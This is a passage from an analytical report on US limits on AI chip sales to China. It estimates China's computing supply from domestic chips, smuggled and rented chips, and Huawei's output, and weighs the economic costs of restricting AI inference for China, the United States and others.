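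Graylin's practical proposals don't depend on the game. In *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, a 2026 interview for the Council on Foreign Relations, he told Lindsay that the two governments should set up hotlines so that neither mistakes a terrorist's attack for the other's. He also said they should warn each other of weaknesses in their banks and power grids, and stop the machines that synthesise biological material, nearly all of which are American or Chinese, from making known dangerous viruses. These steps would help people everywhere without any chip sales. Amodei is sceptical of agreements with Beijing, but he told Schneider that if they made AI 10% safer, "we should absolutely seize that 10%".

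Graylin also wants laboratories to pool their data centres and build one very capable model together, as European countries pool their particle physics at CERN. Companies would then adapt the model for their own customers. This would end a lot of duplicated training, but serving users would still require chips. It would also give China an equal share in the most advanced AI, and so remove the stronger position that Amodei wants for democracies. Graylin concedes that the Chinese state can direct its firms when it sees vital interests at stake, and that some controls might gain time in a war. He asks Washington to narrow its controls to military, biological, nuclear and similar threats.

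### Beijing's promise of AI for all

The Chinese government describes its position in similar language. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes AI as "an international public good that benefits humanity". It urges countries to remove barriers to technology, build data centres and help the Global South to truly use AI. It also calls for public services such as health care, education and transport to lead in adopting it. In July, Xi (2026) told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and prevent a "new historical injustice" (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). In November, he similarly asked Asia-Pacific leaders for "an open, fair, just and nondiscriminatory environment" for cooperation in science and technology (*Remarks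 by Chinese President Xi Jinping*, 2026).

Beijing has also founded the World AI Cooperation Organization. Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan are among the 29 countries that signed the agreement to establish it (Gokce, 2026, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*). The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said at the opening of the conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies" (KBC, 2026, *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*). The material help is modest so far. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, or seven or eight a year for each of the roughly 130 countries in that group. He also offered 30 countries a weather-warning system, which may save more lives than the training.

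These documents promise access to countries rather than to people. The Action Plan calls for respect for national sovereignty, so each government can still decide what its citizens may use. It supports the open flow only of "non-sensitive" technology, and Beijing decides what is sensitive. China imposed sweeping export controls on rare earths in October 2025, and AsiaOne reported a year later that China had proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, though the draft exempts technology that is already public.

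DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* collects specialists' reactions to Xi's July speech. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China thinks the popularity of Chinese open models gives Beijing a rare chance to make other countries dependent on its technology. Johanna Costigan doubts that Beijing would put its promises of equality ahead of its political preferences. Taiwan, for example, is building a language model on its own data and in traditional characters, and she finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting that, however often it calls for respect for other cultures. But she thinks Beijing's offer matters to countries with no frontier laboratory, which are most of the world.

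### Whether the gains would reach households

Patel's case requires little trust in the Chinese government. Poverty fell after the 1970s mostly because the state let people farm, trade and take factory jobs, and employers competed for them, so the state didn't have to hand out the gains. Beijing would similarly have to let firms and families use AI, and its AI Plus plan pushes them to. Competition among Chinese developers would also bring some of the gains to users. According to Graylin, their newest models come within a few percent of the leading American ones at about a tenth of the price, so users benefit even if their wages don't rise.

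The argument is weakest on wages. If AI does much of the work, as Patel assumes in discussing catch-up growth, employers will compete less for workers, and more of the income will go to whoever owns the companies and the chips. Households would then depend on the state to redistribute that income, far more than they did in the 1980s. Graylin and Rosenwasser count China's "common prosperity" agenda and its "golden shares" in AI companies as redistribution already in force. That is too generous, because a golden share is typically a stake of about 1% that gives officials a say in how a company is run, and it sends almost nothing to families.

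Beijing also limits what people can learn from AI. Graylin told Lindsay that the authorities check every model for political messaging before release, and that more than 700 have been through this check. The checks affect answers about the government far more than answers about a rash or a tax form.

Beijing has kept most H200s out of the mainland during a shortage. Graylin told Lindsay that this is because officials value technological independence more than getting ahead a few months sooner. Independence could serve Chinese people well in the long run, especially as Washington has cut off supplies before. For now, though, Beijing is accepting slower AI adoption at home for strategic reasons, and it accuses Washington of slowing that adoption for similar reasons.

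Amodei's proposals depend partly on Beijing, since Chinese regulators would have to approve the foreign cures and let in the rented models. But they depend mainly on Washington, which would control the means of producing the benefits and would have to keep sharing them after securing its lead. After the June directive on Anthropic's models, a Chinese hospital could hardly count on Washington to keep sharing.

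## How far can the United States limit AI use in China?

American rules only partly determine how much AI China can run, though most of the arguments so far assume they determine all of it. China also designs its own chips, smuggles in others, rents more abroad and still has the ones it bought before the rules tightened. How well inference denial could work depends on how much computing power China can get in all these ways, and on how much an economy needs.

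### Where China's computing power comes from

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (April 2026), the fullest public count, adds up the chips from each source. China's total is about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, roughly an eighth of the world's, with a plausible range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
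| Chips of Chinese design | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 190,000–1.3 million |

A second ChinaTalk writer worked separately, starting from what Chinese companies need to train and serve their models, and reached nearly the same total. A Chinese government speech, linked by a reader of the article, put national AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second). If the speaker meant 16-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs at about one petaflop, that equals about 1.6 million H100s, compared with 1.8 million for the total of the table's three rows for chips inside China.

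Measuring China's chips in H100-equivalents understates its capacity to run models, which also depends on memory speed. By ChinaTalk's count, Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s, which equal only 224,000 H100s in arithmetic speed but about 1.8 million in memory speed. The H20, which the United States allowed China to buy, may well be China's largest single asset for inference, and export rules cannot recover the chips already sold.

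The count leaves out the H200, including the 600,000 or so that Beijing has held in Hong Kong. That figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia's licensed sales last quarter were $2.4 billion, which would be $4,000 per chip for 600,000 chips, a small fraction of what an H200 costs. Either Nvidia booked most of the sales in another quarter or the figure is too high. If it is right, though, letting the chips into the mainland would raise the computing power there by a third. American export rules already treat Hong Kong as part of China, as Morrison Foerster notes, so whether to let them in is now mostly Beijing's decision.

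### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the world's computing power, estimates in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the compute there. This is higher than ChinaTalk's figure. Epoch started with court cases and press investigations, which allege that nearly 300,000 were diverted. It then assumed that about a quarter of all smuggling is discovered, and allowed for false allegations and for chips that never arrived. This gave an estimate of about 530,000. A separate estimate, based on the number of dealers in China and how much each one sells, came to about 700,000. Epoch combined the two estimates to get 660,000.

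Epoch and ChinaTalk differ mostly on which chips people smuggled. Epoch thinks about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, which do far more arithmetic than H100s.

The estimate of smuggled compute depends most on the detection rate, which nobody knows. Epoch's guess of a quarter is based on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, and its plausible range is 10% to 80%. That puts smuggled compute between 290,000 and 1.6 million, and at the high end it would be most of the AI compute in China. Newer evidence suggests that the trade is large. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* compares customs records for 2024 and 2025, in which China reported $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia but Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion leaving for China.

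Smuggling has given China about as much compute as legal imports have, or more. Perfect enforcement would stop further smuggling but would not recover the chips already in China.

### Chips rented abroad

Rented chips are the largest and least certain item in ChinaTalk's table. None of the four big American cloud companies would tell ChinaTalk's analyst how much of their capacity serves Chinese firms, so the estimate relies on press reports, tender documents and known projects. The biggest of these projects is a data centre that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia.

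It is unclear how much these chips help ordinary users in China. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use them for large training runs, because of the delay over long distances. The same reader who found the government speech thought the bigger obstacle was China's own restrictions on sending user data abroad. If so, those restrictions should limit everyday use even more, since a hospital's requests to a model contain its patients' records. Rented chips would then help the Chinese economy mainly by handling research and foreign customers, which would free machines in China for domestic use.

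Rented chips are the part of China's supply that Washington can reduce fastest, because the November 2026 rule on remote access covers them directly. Without them, ChinaTalk's total would fall by more than a third.

The rule may matter even more for the sales it prevents. The low end of the Jefferies forecast is $44 billion of lost Nvidia revenue next year, enough to buy 1.1 million top Blackwell chips at $40,000 each. Those chips would equal roughly 2.7 million H100s, nearly as much computing power as China had from all sources in April. This surely overstates the computing power China would lose, because the revenue includes networking equipment and the rule also restricts sales to non-Chinese customers in five countries. But even half that amount would exceed what Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce in 2026.

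### What Huawei can make

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against 5.9 million for Nvidia. Nvidia's chips are also much faster, so the gap in computing power is far wider, at 880,000 H100-equivalents for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia. Huawei would produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, and at most 6% within Epoch's uncertainty range.

The estimate starts from memory. For each source of memory open to Huawei, Epoch worked out how many chips it could equip:

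- About 750,000 chips of a type called the 950PR, which uses slower, more ordinary memory that Chinese factories already make in quantity.
- About 430,000 of the older 910C, with HBM that Huawei stockpiled from Samsung before the December 2024 controls or that smugglers brought in later.
- About 240,000 of the 950DT, Huawei's best chip, with Chinese-made HBM.
- About 80,000 more 950DTs with smuggled HBM, a figure that Epoch calls highly speculative.

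Epoch then divided each chip's arithmetic speed by the H100's and multiplied the result by the number of chips. A 950DT does arithmetic about half as fast as an H100. The total of 1.5 million matches what Huawei expects, according to The Wall Street Journal.

Memory is the bottleneck because China can make processors faster than it can make high-bandwidth memory (HBM). SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, calculated that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could make tens of millions of processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) a year if it gave Huawei all its advanced capacity. That capacity is tiny by Taiwanese standards, and many of the dies are defective, but Huawei would still have more dies than it could pair with memory. HBM is made by stacking memory chips, which is a complex process, and CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has only begun to produce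 it in volume.

Huawei relied on stockpiled foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025. Chinese firms had bought about 13 million stacks before the controls took effect, and Epoch expects them to use up the last of it in 2026. After that, Huawei will depend on domestic and smuggled HBM and on chip designs that don't use HBM. If it used only Chinese-made HBM, its output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Supply may be tightest in the years just after the stockpile runs out.

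The memory constraint should ease around 2028. CXMT devoted some 5,000 wafers a month to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) at the end of 2025, and SemiAnalysis expects 30,000 in 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. Nvidia had 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Chinese factories could supply to Huawei, and Epoch expects that ratio to fall to 11 by 2028. By then, Huawei's weaker processors will hold it back more than its memory supply. American and allied controls on chipmaking machines keep SMIC from packing transistors as densely as Taiwan's TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's advantage in processing power per gigabyte of memory should widen from about 3 times in 2026 to 9 times in 2028.

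### Why the forecasts differ

In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025, McGuire made a forecast that was deliberately generous to Huawei. He assumed that it would make 800,000 chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Even so, he found that Huawei's computing power would equal only 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. His median forecast assumed half as many chips, and had Huawei falling from under 3% of Nvidia's computing power to 1% by 2027.

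The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) put Huawei's share at 1–4% in 2025 and 1–2% in 2026. These figures are lower than McGuire's partly because the paper compared Huawei with every American chip company, including the makers of Google's and Amazon's chips, which is the better measure of America's lead. Broadcom, which makes Google's AI chips, shipped about two million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, more than double Huawei's output for the whole year.

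The forecasters also disagreed about memory. The Institute for Progress cited two outside estimates for 2026, one in which Huawei's production fell by more than half for lack of HBM and another in which it rose by two-thirds. These come to roughly 240,000 and 620,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch's estimate of 880,000 is higher than both because it includes about 380,000 from the 950PR, a chip that uses no HBM. Without that chip, Epoch's estimate would be about 500,000, which is between the other two.

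All three agree that Huawei is far behind, but they have tended to underestimate how many chips it would make. In June 2025 the Commerce Department thought China would produce 200,000 AI chips that year. McGuire doubled the highest public estimate to get a generous 800,000, which is how many Epoch now thinks Huawei made. The relative gap has barely changed because Nvidia grew too. But the error matters to anyone who wants to keep Chinese firms short of computing power, because those firms care more about how many chips they can get than about how Huawei's output compares with Nvidia's.

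### Better odds for inference

Huawei is more competitive when its chips are used to run models. Its 950DT reads memory at 4 terabytes a second, compared with 8 for the B300, Nvidia's most powerful Blackwell chip. Epoch guesses that the 950DT costs about $20,000, half as much as a B300, which would give the two chips the same memory speed per dollar. The B300 would still do 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar. Huawei has not published a price, and its software is less mature than Nvidia's, so it probably wastes more of the chip's capacity.

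The 950PR is good at reading a long prompt, but its slow memory makes it poor at writing an answer. An operator can use one kind of chip to read and another to write, so Huawei can reserve its scarce HBM for the chips that write. The combined memory speed of Huawei's 2026 chips equals that of about 1.15 million H100s, some 30% more than the earlier calculation gives.

A good price only helps firms that can get the chips, and 320,000 950DTs is a small supply for companies the size of ByteDance and Alibaba. But parity per dollar means a Chinese firm with Huawei's chips needn't pay much more than an American firm to run models.

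Older American chips also remain useful for inference. Nvidia has advertised Blackwell as 30 times better than the H200 at running models, but the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) found that this compares Blackwell's best case with the H200's worst. Per dollar, the two are about level on many inference jobs, though Blackwell is up to five times better on jobs that suit it. So a rule that keeps China one or two generations behind raises the cost of everyday AI much less than the generation gap implies.

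Better software is the other reason for caution. Epoch cites measurements in which one of Nvidia's newest Blackwell chips, running at the same speed for each user, produced 1,920 tokens a second with one serving program and 9,228 with another, nearly five times as many. Such gains help American firms too, but they also let China serve more workers with the same chips, and inference denial aims to limit the number of workers served.

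### How scarce chips are in China

Zhipu's cap on new sign-ups and the soaring price of H200 servers suggest that demand has grown at least as fast. McGuire points out that DeepSeek has repeatedly complained in public that computing power is its biggest constraint, including in the December 2025 technical paper for its V3.2 model.

McGuire also notes that American cloud companies invest seven times as much in AI data centres as Chinese ones, a ratio Goldman Sachs expects to reach nine by 2027. He attributes the gap to China's shortage of chips. That shortage, which Beijing partly caused, probably explains most of the gap, but Chinese AI companies also charge much less for their models, which gives them less reason to build data centres.

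These complaints come from firms that build models or sell tools for agents, which suggests that the shortage slows new and heavy uses before it affects established ones.

### Tokens for each Chinese worker

A rough calculation can show which uses a shortage could affect. It assumes that each H100-equivalent produces 2,000 tokens a second, the round figure used earlier. The Blackwell measurements support this figure. A Blackwell of that kind has about 2.4 times an H100's memory speed, so an H100 should produce between 800 and 3,900 tokens a second.

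OpenAI used most of its compute for research in 2024, according to the Carnegie Endowment, so this estimate assumes that half of China's chips run models for users. It also assumes that those chips are busy half the time, because people work during the day and sleep at night. Each H100-equivalent in the country would then supply users with an average of about 43 million tokens a day. China has about 730 million workers.

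Huawei's 2026 output of 880,000 H100-equivalents would supply 38 trillion tokens a day, or about 52,000 for each Chinese worker. All the chips ChinaTalk counted, including rented ones, would supply about 166,000 tokens a day per worker. The chips inside China alone would supply about 107,000.

In the earlier examples, a chatbot user uses 20,000 tokens a day and a person who hands long jobs to agents uses 2 million. Giving every worker in China a chatbot would take about 340,000 H100-equivalents, less than a fifth of the number already in the country, so no American policy can prevent it now. Even at only 800 tokens a second per chip, China would need fewer than half the chips it already has at home.

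Supplying agents to one worker in ten, however, would take 3.4 million H100-equivalents, more than China has at home and abroad. That estimate depends on its assumptions. At 3,900 tokens a second, the chips inside China could just about meet the demand. Agents also spend many of their tokens rereading earlier work, which takes less computing power than writing, so 2 million tokens may overstate their needs.

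The Institute for Progress assumes that three-quarters of American chips stay in the United States. If that share holds for Nvidia's 2026 output, then by the same calculation the chips that stay would by themselves supply each of about 165 million American workers with 4.5 million tokens a day. That is nearly 90 times what Huawei's output would give a Chinese worker. The gap per worker is much wider than the gap in chips because China has more than four times as many workers.

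The United States can currently limit agents and other heavy uses of AI in China, but it can do little to restrict the simpler help that most people now get from AI.

### Would 750,000 H200s have tripled China's compute?

The Next Web reports that in May 2026, shortly before the Trump-Xi summit in Beijing, Washington cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200 chips each, for a maximum of about 750,000. The January rule would have allowed more. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026) put its cap at the equivalent of nearly 900,000 H200s, and the Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) put it at up to a million chips.

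The claim that these sales would triple China's computing power comes from the Council on Foreign Relations' *Media Briefing* on the summit. McGuire told reporters that 750,000 H200s would probably provide twice the AI computing power China could make that year, and would triple its capacity. When the moderator, Rush Doshi, asked whether he meant triple the current baseline, McGuire answered, "That they can bring online this year, yes." Doshi then summed up, without that qualification, that the sales would triple China's computing power.

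McGuire's version compares the H200s with one year's new supply and implies that China would make only about 375,000 H100-equivalents in 2026. An H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as an H100, so it is easy to work out how much the sales would add to other baselines.

| Baseline | H100-equivalents | After adding 750,000 H200s |
|---|---|---|
| Output implied by McGuire's remark | 375,000 | 3 times as much |
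| McGuire's median forecast of December 2025 for Huawei's 2026 output | 640,000 | 2.2 times |
| Epoch's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output | 880,000 | 1.9 times |
| Chips inside China, April 2026 | 1.8 million | 1.4 times |
| All chips China can use, April 2026 | 2.8 million | 1.3 times |

Like McGuire's remark, a calculation by IAPS implies that China produces few chips. IAPS calculated that sales at the full cap, which it put at 890,000 chips, would raise China's total processing power by more than 250% over its projected 2026 baseline. Much of the disagreement is over how many chips China makes. McGuire told the briefing that it makes about a tenth as many as the United States. A tenth of Nvidia's 5.9 million would be about 590,000, while Epoch's figure for Huawei alone is 1.5 million.

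The better-supported claim is that the H200 sales would have nearly doubled a year's domestic supply, which is still a large increase. In the worked example, the H200s would add 44,000 tokens a day for each Chinese worker to the 52,000 from Huawei's chips. Comparing the chips by memory speed gives much the same ratio, because the H200 is better than the H100 on that measure, and so are Huawei's chips taken together. However, the sales would have added only a little over a quarter to the total computing power China can already use.

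### How long the limit can bind

According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, Trump told Fox News in November that the United States might let China buy Blackwells in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced chips. Epoch expects China's memory shortage to ease at about the same time.

If Washington refuses instead, and also stops smuggling and renting, China would rely on its existing stock and on Huawei and its domestic rivals. In Epoch's optimistic case for 2030, Chinese factories process two million memory wafers a month and devote 30% of them to HBM, and Huawei produces 12–18 million H100-equivalents that year, up from 880,000 in 2026. Smuggled memory would matter less. Epoch found that even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese factories could supply, an implausible $40 billion worth, its output would reach only 11% of Nvidia's.

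Whether the controls speed up this expansion is a separate dispute. In the optimistic case, Huawei's 2030 chips alone would supply between 700,000 and a little over a million tokens a day per Chinese worker, even without better software. That is enough to give agents to between a third and a half of the workforce. Nvidia's output would still be about seven times Huawei's even if it stopped growing in 2028, which is unlikely because the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide has been growing about 2.5-fold a year.

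Heim's argument, that America gains by running many more AI workers than China does, could therefore hold well into the 2030s. The United States could keep agents scarce in Chinese offices for less time, perhaps four years if optimistic forecasts for Huawei prove right, and longer if CXMT struggles to make HBM in volume. The scarcity would end sooner if Beijing let in the H200s in Hong Kong, or if software kept getting more tokens from each chip.

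## What would limits cost China, the United States and others?

The cost to China of having fewer agents and other heavy uses of AI depends on how much they add to its economy. The Chinese government expects them to add a great deal, but economists' estimates of AI's effect on growth differ more than tenfold.

### What Beijing wants AI to do

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued the AI Plus plan in August 2025. The plan covers science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, government and international cooperation, according to *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The State Council wants the "penetration rate" of agents and smart devices to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

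China's government gave no guidance on how to measure penetration for its 70% target, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything*. If a phone with a built-in assistant counts, phone makers could meet the target almost by themselves. If the target means that 70% of workers delegate real work to agents, China will need vastly more inference. A companion plan for manufacturing, translated by CSET as *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, has targets that are easier to count. By 2027 the government wants 1,000 industrial agents, 500 typical applications and 1,000 model companies for others to copy.

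In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026), Chan told the House Select Committee on the CCP that Chinese policymakers mainly want AI as a general-purpose technology for manufacturing, health care, education and government services, and are not aiming to match human intelligence. The Standard's *China's token consumption to reach 100 quadrillion in 2026* (2026) reports that the research institute of China Telecom, a state-owned phone company, expects inference to make up 80% of the country's demand for computing power. If Chan is right, a limit on inference would damage the uses of AI that Beijing values most.

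### How much AI China already uses

China had 602 million generative AI users at the end of 2025, according to the official count in Xinhua's *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges* (2026). Global Times' *China’s generative AI user base exceeds 700 million in H1* (2026) reports more than 700 million six months later, just over half the population.

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) gives a much lower figure, 16.4% of working-age people in China, against 31.3% in the United States. Microsoft starts from data on the use of its own products and adjusts for countries where people use other devices. Most people in China reach AI through Chinese phone apps, so the adjustment has to account for a lot of missing use, and the figure is probably too low. The official figures also put China behind, though by less. China Innovation Watch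 (2026) compares 42.8% for China at the end of 2025 with 54.6% for the United States.

The United States has the most chips, but Microsoft ranks it 21st in the world for AI use, far behind the United Arab Emirates at 70.1% and Singapore at 63.4%. For simple uses, habits, language and government policy seem to matter more than a country's stock of chips.

AI use in China has grown much faster than the number of users. Chinese models processed about 500 trillion tokens a day in June 2026, nearly four times as many as in December, according to a government research institute cited in Global Times' *China's token prices double, usage triples amid AI application boom* (2026). That is about four times the total the earlier calculation gave for all the chips China can use. Such counts normally include text that a model only reads, which takes less computing power to process, so China's chips can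 process more tokens than that calculation implied.

The earlier figure of 2 million tokens a day for someone who relies on agents also looks high for office work. During this autumn's shopping festival, Alibaba sold 100,000 monthly memberships of its office tool, QwenWork, in half an hour. Global Times' *China's daily AI token use surges to 140 trillion* (2026) equates them with about 2 trillion tokens, or 20 million per member, which is some 670,000 a day. If one Chinese worker in ten used that much, they would need 49 trillion tokens a day, a tenth of June's total. Seventy per cent of workers would need about 340 trillion. Light office agents therefore seem to be within China's reach already, and a limit would mostly hold back heavier ones.

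Supply is still tight. The average price of using a Chinese model nearly doubled between the second half of 2025 and 2026. The end of a price war probably explains part of the rise, but customers tripled their use while paying the higher prices.

Official figures show that more than 30% of China's larger manufacturers, those with yearly sales of at least 20 million yuan (about $3 million), use AI. China Innovation Watch cites an IDC figure of 47.5% for industrial companies, up from 9.6% a year earlier. A jump that size suggests that the figure depends heavily on how AI use is defined. Wang Weiming, chief engineer of China's industry ministry, said that AI inspects products more than six times as efficiently as people and has cut the time for early drug research by 40%, according to Xinhua's *Average Daily Use Above 140 Trillion* (2026, in Korean). These are presumably his best examples. Inspection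 cameras tend to run on small models that need few advanced chips, so a limit on inference would barely affect them.

Leading Chinese hospitals run large models on their own machines. *Development and Deployment of DeepSeek‐Based Applications in Healthcare* covers 20 of the country's top hospitals, including Peking Union Medical College Hospital, which uses the full 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1. A single server with eight H20s has enough memory to hold that model. According to the same study, small hospitals may not be able to do this, though they have the most to gain. *Medical damage liability risk of medical AI* calls the shortage of medical resources a long-standing problem in China and describes hospitals using DeepSeek to sort patients before they see a doctor, support diagnosis and follow up afterwards.

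About a third of generative AI users, or well over 200 million people, use it for office work such as writing work summaries, minutes or slides. The north-eastern province of Liaoning uses an agent on its public-service hotline to send each request to the right department. The agent is over 90% accurate, and response times have fallen by 30%.

### From tasks to growth

Economists usually estimate AI's effect on output by multiplying four numbers: the share of tasks that AI can help with, the share of those tasks where firms find it worth using, the labour cost it saves on each, and labour's share of all costs. The method rests on a theorem that Charles Hulten published in 1978, which works well as long as the savings are fairly small.

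Daron Acemoglu of MIT estimated that AI could affect about 20% of work tasks, that about 23% of those would be profitable to automate within ten years, that AI would cut labor costs in those tasks by about 27%, and that labor makes up about 57% of their total cost. Multiplied together, these figures give a productivity gain of 0.7% over ten years, or 0.07% a year. A bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, ranks this among the lowest estimates. Three studies from 2024, including one from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, estimated gains of 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points a year, partly because they judged that AI could affect more of each industry's work.

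At the other extreme, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) measured how much more people get done in consulting, data analysis and management as models grow, and projected the trend forward. It multiplied a 19.9% share of tasks by a 175.1% productivity boost and a 57% labour share to get a productivity gain of about 20% over ten years.

That figure is far too high. First, it treats a 175% boost in output per worker as a 175% cost saving. A worker who does the work of 2.75 people saves 64% of the labour cost. Using 64% reduces the gain to about 7%, or somewhat more if people buy more of what has become cheaper. Second, the calculation assumes that firms adopt AI for every task it can help with. If they adopt it for only 23% of those tasks, as Acemoglu assumes, the gain is under 2%. Most of the gap between the optimists' estimates and Acemoglu's therefore comes from assumptions about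 adoption, which a shortage of chips would limit.

For countries other than the United States, the most useful estimates come from the IMF. Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, modelled the world economy using each country's exposure to AI, preparedness for it and access to it. They found that advanced economies could gain more than twice as much as low-income ones. A column from RIETI, a Japanese research institute, gives ten-year figures that appear to come from the same model. World output rises by 1.3% in a cautious scenario and nearly 4% in an optimistic one, in which the United States gains 5.4% and emerging markets 3.0–3.5%. Both scenarios assume that no country restricts AI technology.

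China might gain more from AI than the average emerging market, because it has invested heavily in it. But many of its people work on farms and building sites, where AI can do less so far, and its lower wages make each hour saved worth less than in America. A gain of about 0.3% a year is a reasonable middle estimate. The IMF (2026) expects China's growth to slow from 5% in 2025 to 3.7% in 2029, so a gain of that size would offset roughly a quarter of the slowdown.

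Firms have gained less from AI so far than individual workers have. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that AI typically raises productivity by 20–60% in controlled studies and by 15–30% in most workplace experiments. But *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) found only modest effects in labour surveys and government records, which it attributes largely to the time it takes to reorganise. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found no significant link between adopting AI and revenue per employee up to 2025, although only 5.7% of those companies had adopted it deeply by then. Agents have become much more capable since, so the next few years may look different. Even so, a company that hasn't yet changed how it works will lose little at first if it runs short of tokens.

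### A worked example

The following calculation is an illustration, not a forecast, of how much smaller China's output could be in the fifth year of a shortage that blocked part of the AI inference it would otherwise have used. The three cases assume that unrestricted AI would add 0.1, 0.3 or 1 percentage point to annual output growth. The low and high cases are the ends of the Bank for International Settlements' range for productivity gains, rounded up because output usually rises somewhat more than productivity as firms invest.

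China's economy was worth about $19 trillion in late 2025, according to Zawya's *IMF keeps China 2026 GDP forecast at 4.5%* (2026), and should be close to $20 trillion now. After five years, AI would be adding $100 billion, $300 billion or $1 trillion a year.

It is harder to estimate how much of that gain China would lose if it lost a given share of its inference. The example assumes that the gain grows with the square root of the inference used, so a country needs four times as many tokens to get twice the benefit. The share of the gain lost is then one minus the square root of the share of inference that remains. If half remains, China loses about 29% of the gain, because the square root of 0.5 is about 0.71.

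| Inference blocked | Share of the gain lost | Low case | Middle case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 13% | $13 billion | $40 billion | $130 billion |
| Half | 29% | $29 billion | $88 billion | $290 billion |
| Nine-tenths | 68% | $68 billion | $205 billion | $680 billion |

In the middle case, losing half of its inference would reduce China's output by 0.44%, or about $60 per person a year. At the 4% growth the IMF expects for 2027, the economy would make up that loss in about six weeks. If the loss built up evenly over the five years, it would total around $260 billion. In the high case, the same shortage would take more than four months of growth to make up.

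The square root is a guess, and nobody has measured the curve for a whole country. But the loss is probably less than proportional, because people short of tokens give up their least valuable uses first. Liu Dingding, an industry analyst, told Global Times that making a short drama with AI can take far more tokens than drafting an article. A country could give up many such dramas before it had to ration tokens for its hotlines. If the loss were proportional instead, blocking half of the inference would cost $150 billion in the middle case.

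When token prices rise, however, the uses that do the most good will not always get the tokens they need. A film studio may outbid a county clinic. The two might add the same amount to national income, but most people would miss the clinic more. Beijing could direct tokens to hospitals and schools, although it would probably put some of its own priorities first.

### How the loss could be larger

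Partly adopting AI may be worse for a company than not adopting it at all. The study of S&P 500 companies found that those in the early stages of adoption were 1–3% less profitable than those that had not adopted AI, while those that had built it deeply into their work were about 6% more profitable. Successful companies may find deep adoption easier, so the figures don't prove that AI caused the higher profits. But if companies have to pay for training and reorganisation before they benefit, a shortage that kept Chinese firms at the early stage would leave them with the costs and few of the gains. Losing half the inference could then remove more than half the benefit.

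Slower research could add much more to the loss. A hotline agent saves the same amount each year, while a research agent can raise an economy's growth rate. If a chip shortage reduced the growth China gets from AI research by 0.2 percentage points a year, output would be 1% lower after five years. That is $200 billion a year, more than twice the middle-case loss from halving inference. The loss would continue after the chips arrived, because China would still have to catch up on the missing discoveries. The Bank for International Settlements notes that the higher estimates of AI's benefits include one from 2023 in which AI keeps leading to new innovations.

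China could make up part of this loss by learning from research done elsewhere, as it has for decades, while other countries would miss some Chinese discoveries. The worked example leaves out both effects.

### What American companies lose

The direct losses fall on chipmakers. When Washington stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia reported a charge of $5.5 billion, according to ITIF. Jefferies forecasts that the November 2026 rule will lead to at least $44 billion of lost revenue in a year. That $44 billion is eight times Nvidia's charge and half of China's loss in the middle case above.

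*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), by researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and elsewhere, studied American suppliers whose Chinese customers had come under earlier export controls. The suppliers lost about $130 billion in market value in total, and their profits, employment and bank borrowing also fell. They cut ties with some Chinese customers that the controls did not cover, and the researchers found no sign that they replaced the lost business at home or in friendly countries.

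Those results probably overstate what Nvidia loses now, because Nvidia still has more orders than it can fill. The suppliers in the study sold all kinds of goods, and most had no other buyers waiting.

Chip equipment makers are in a weaker position than Nvidia. ITIF accepts that controls on their machines impose real costs on American and allied toolmakers, and says those companies need to find other markets. A limit on inference meant to last into the 2030s would cost them heavily.

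### Who gets the chips instead

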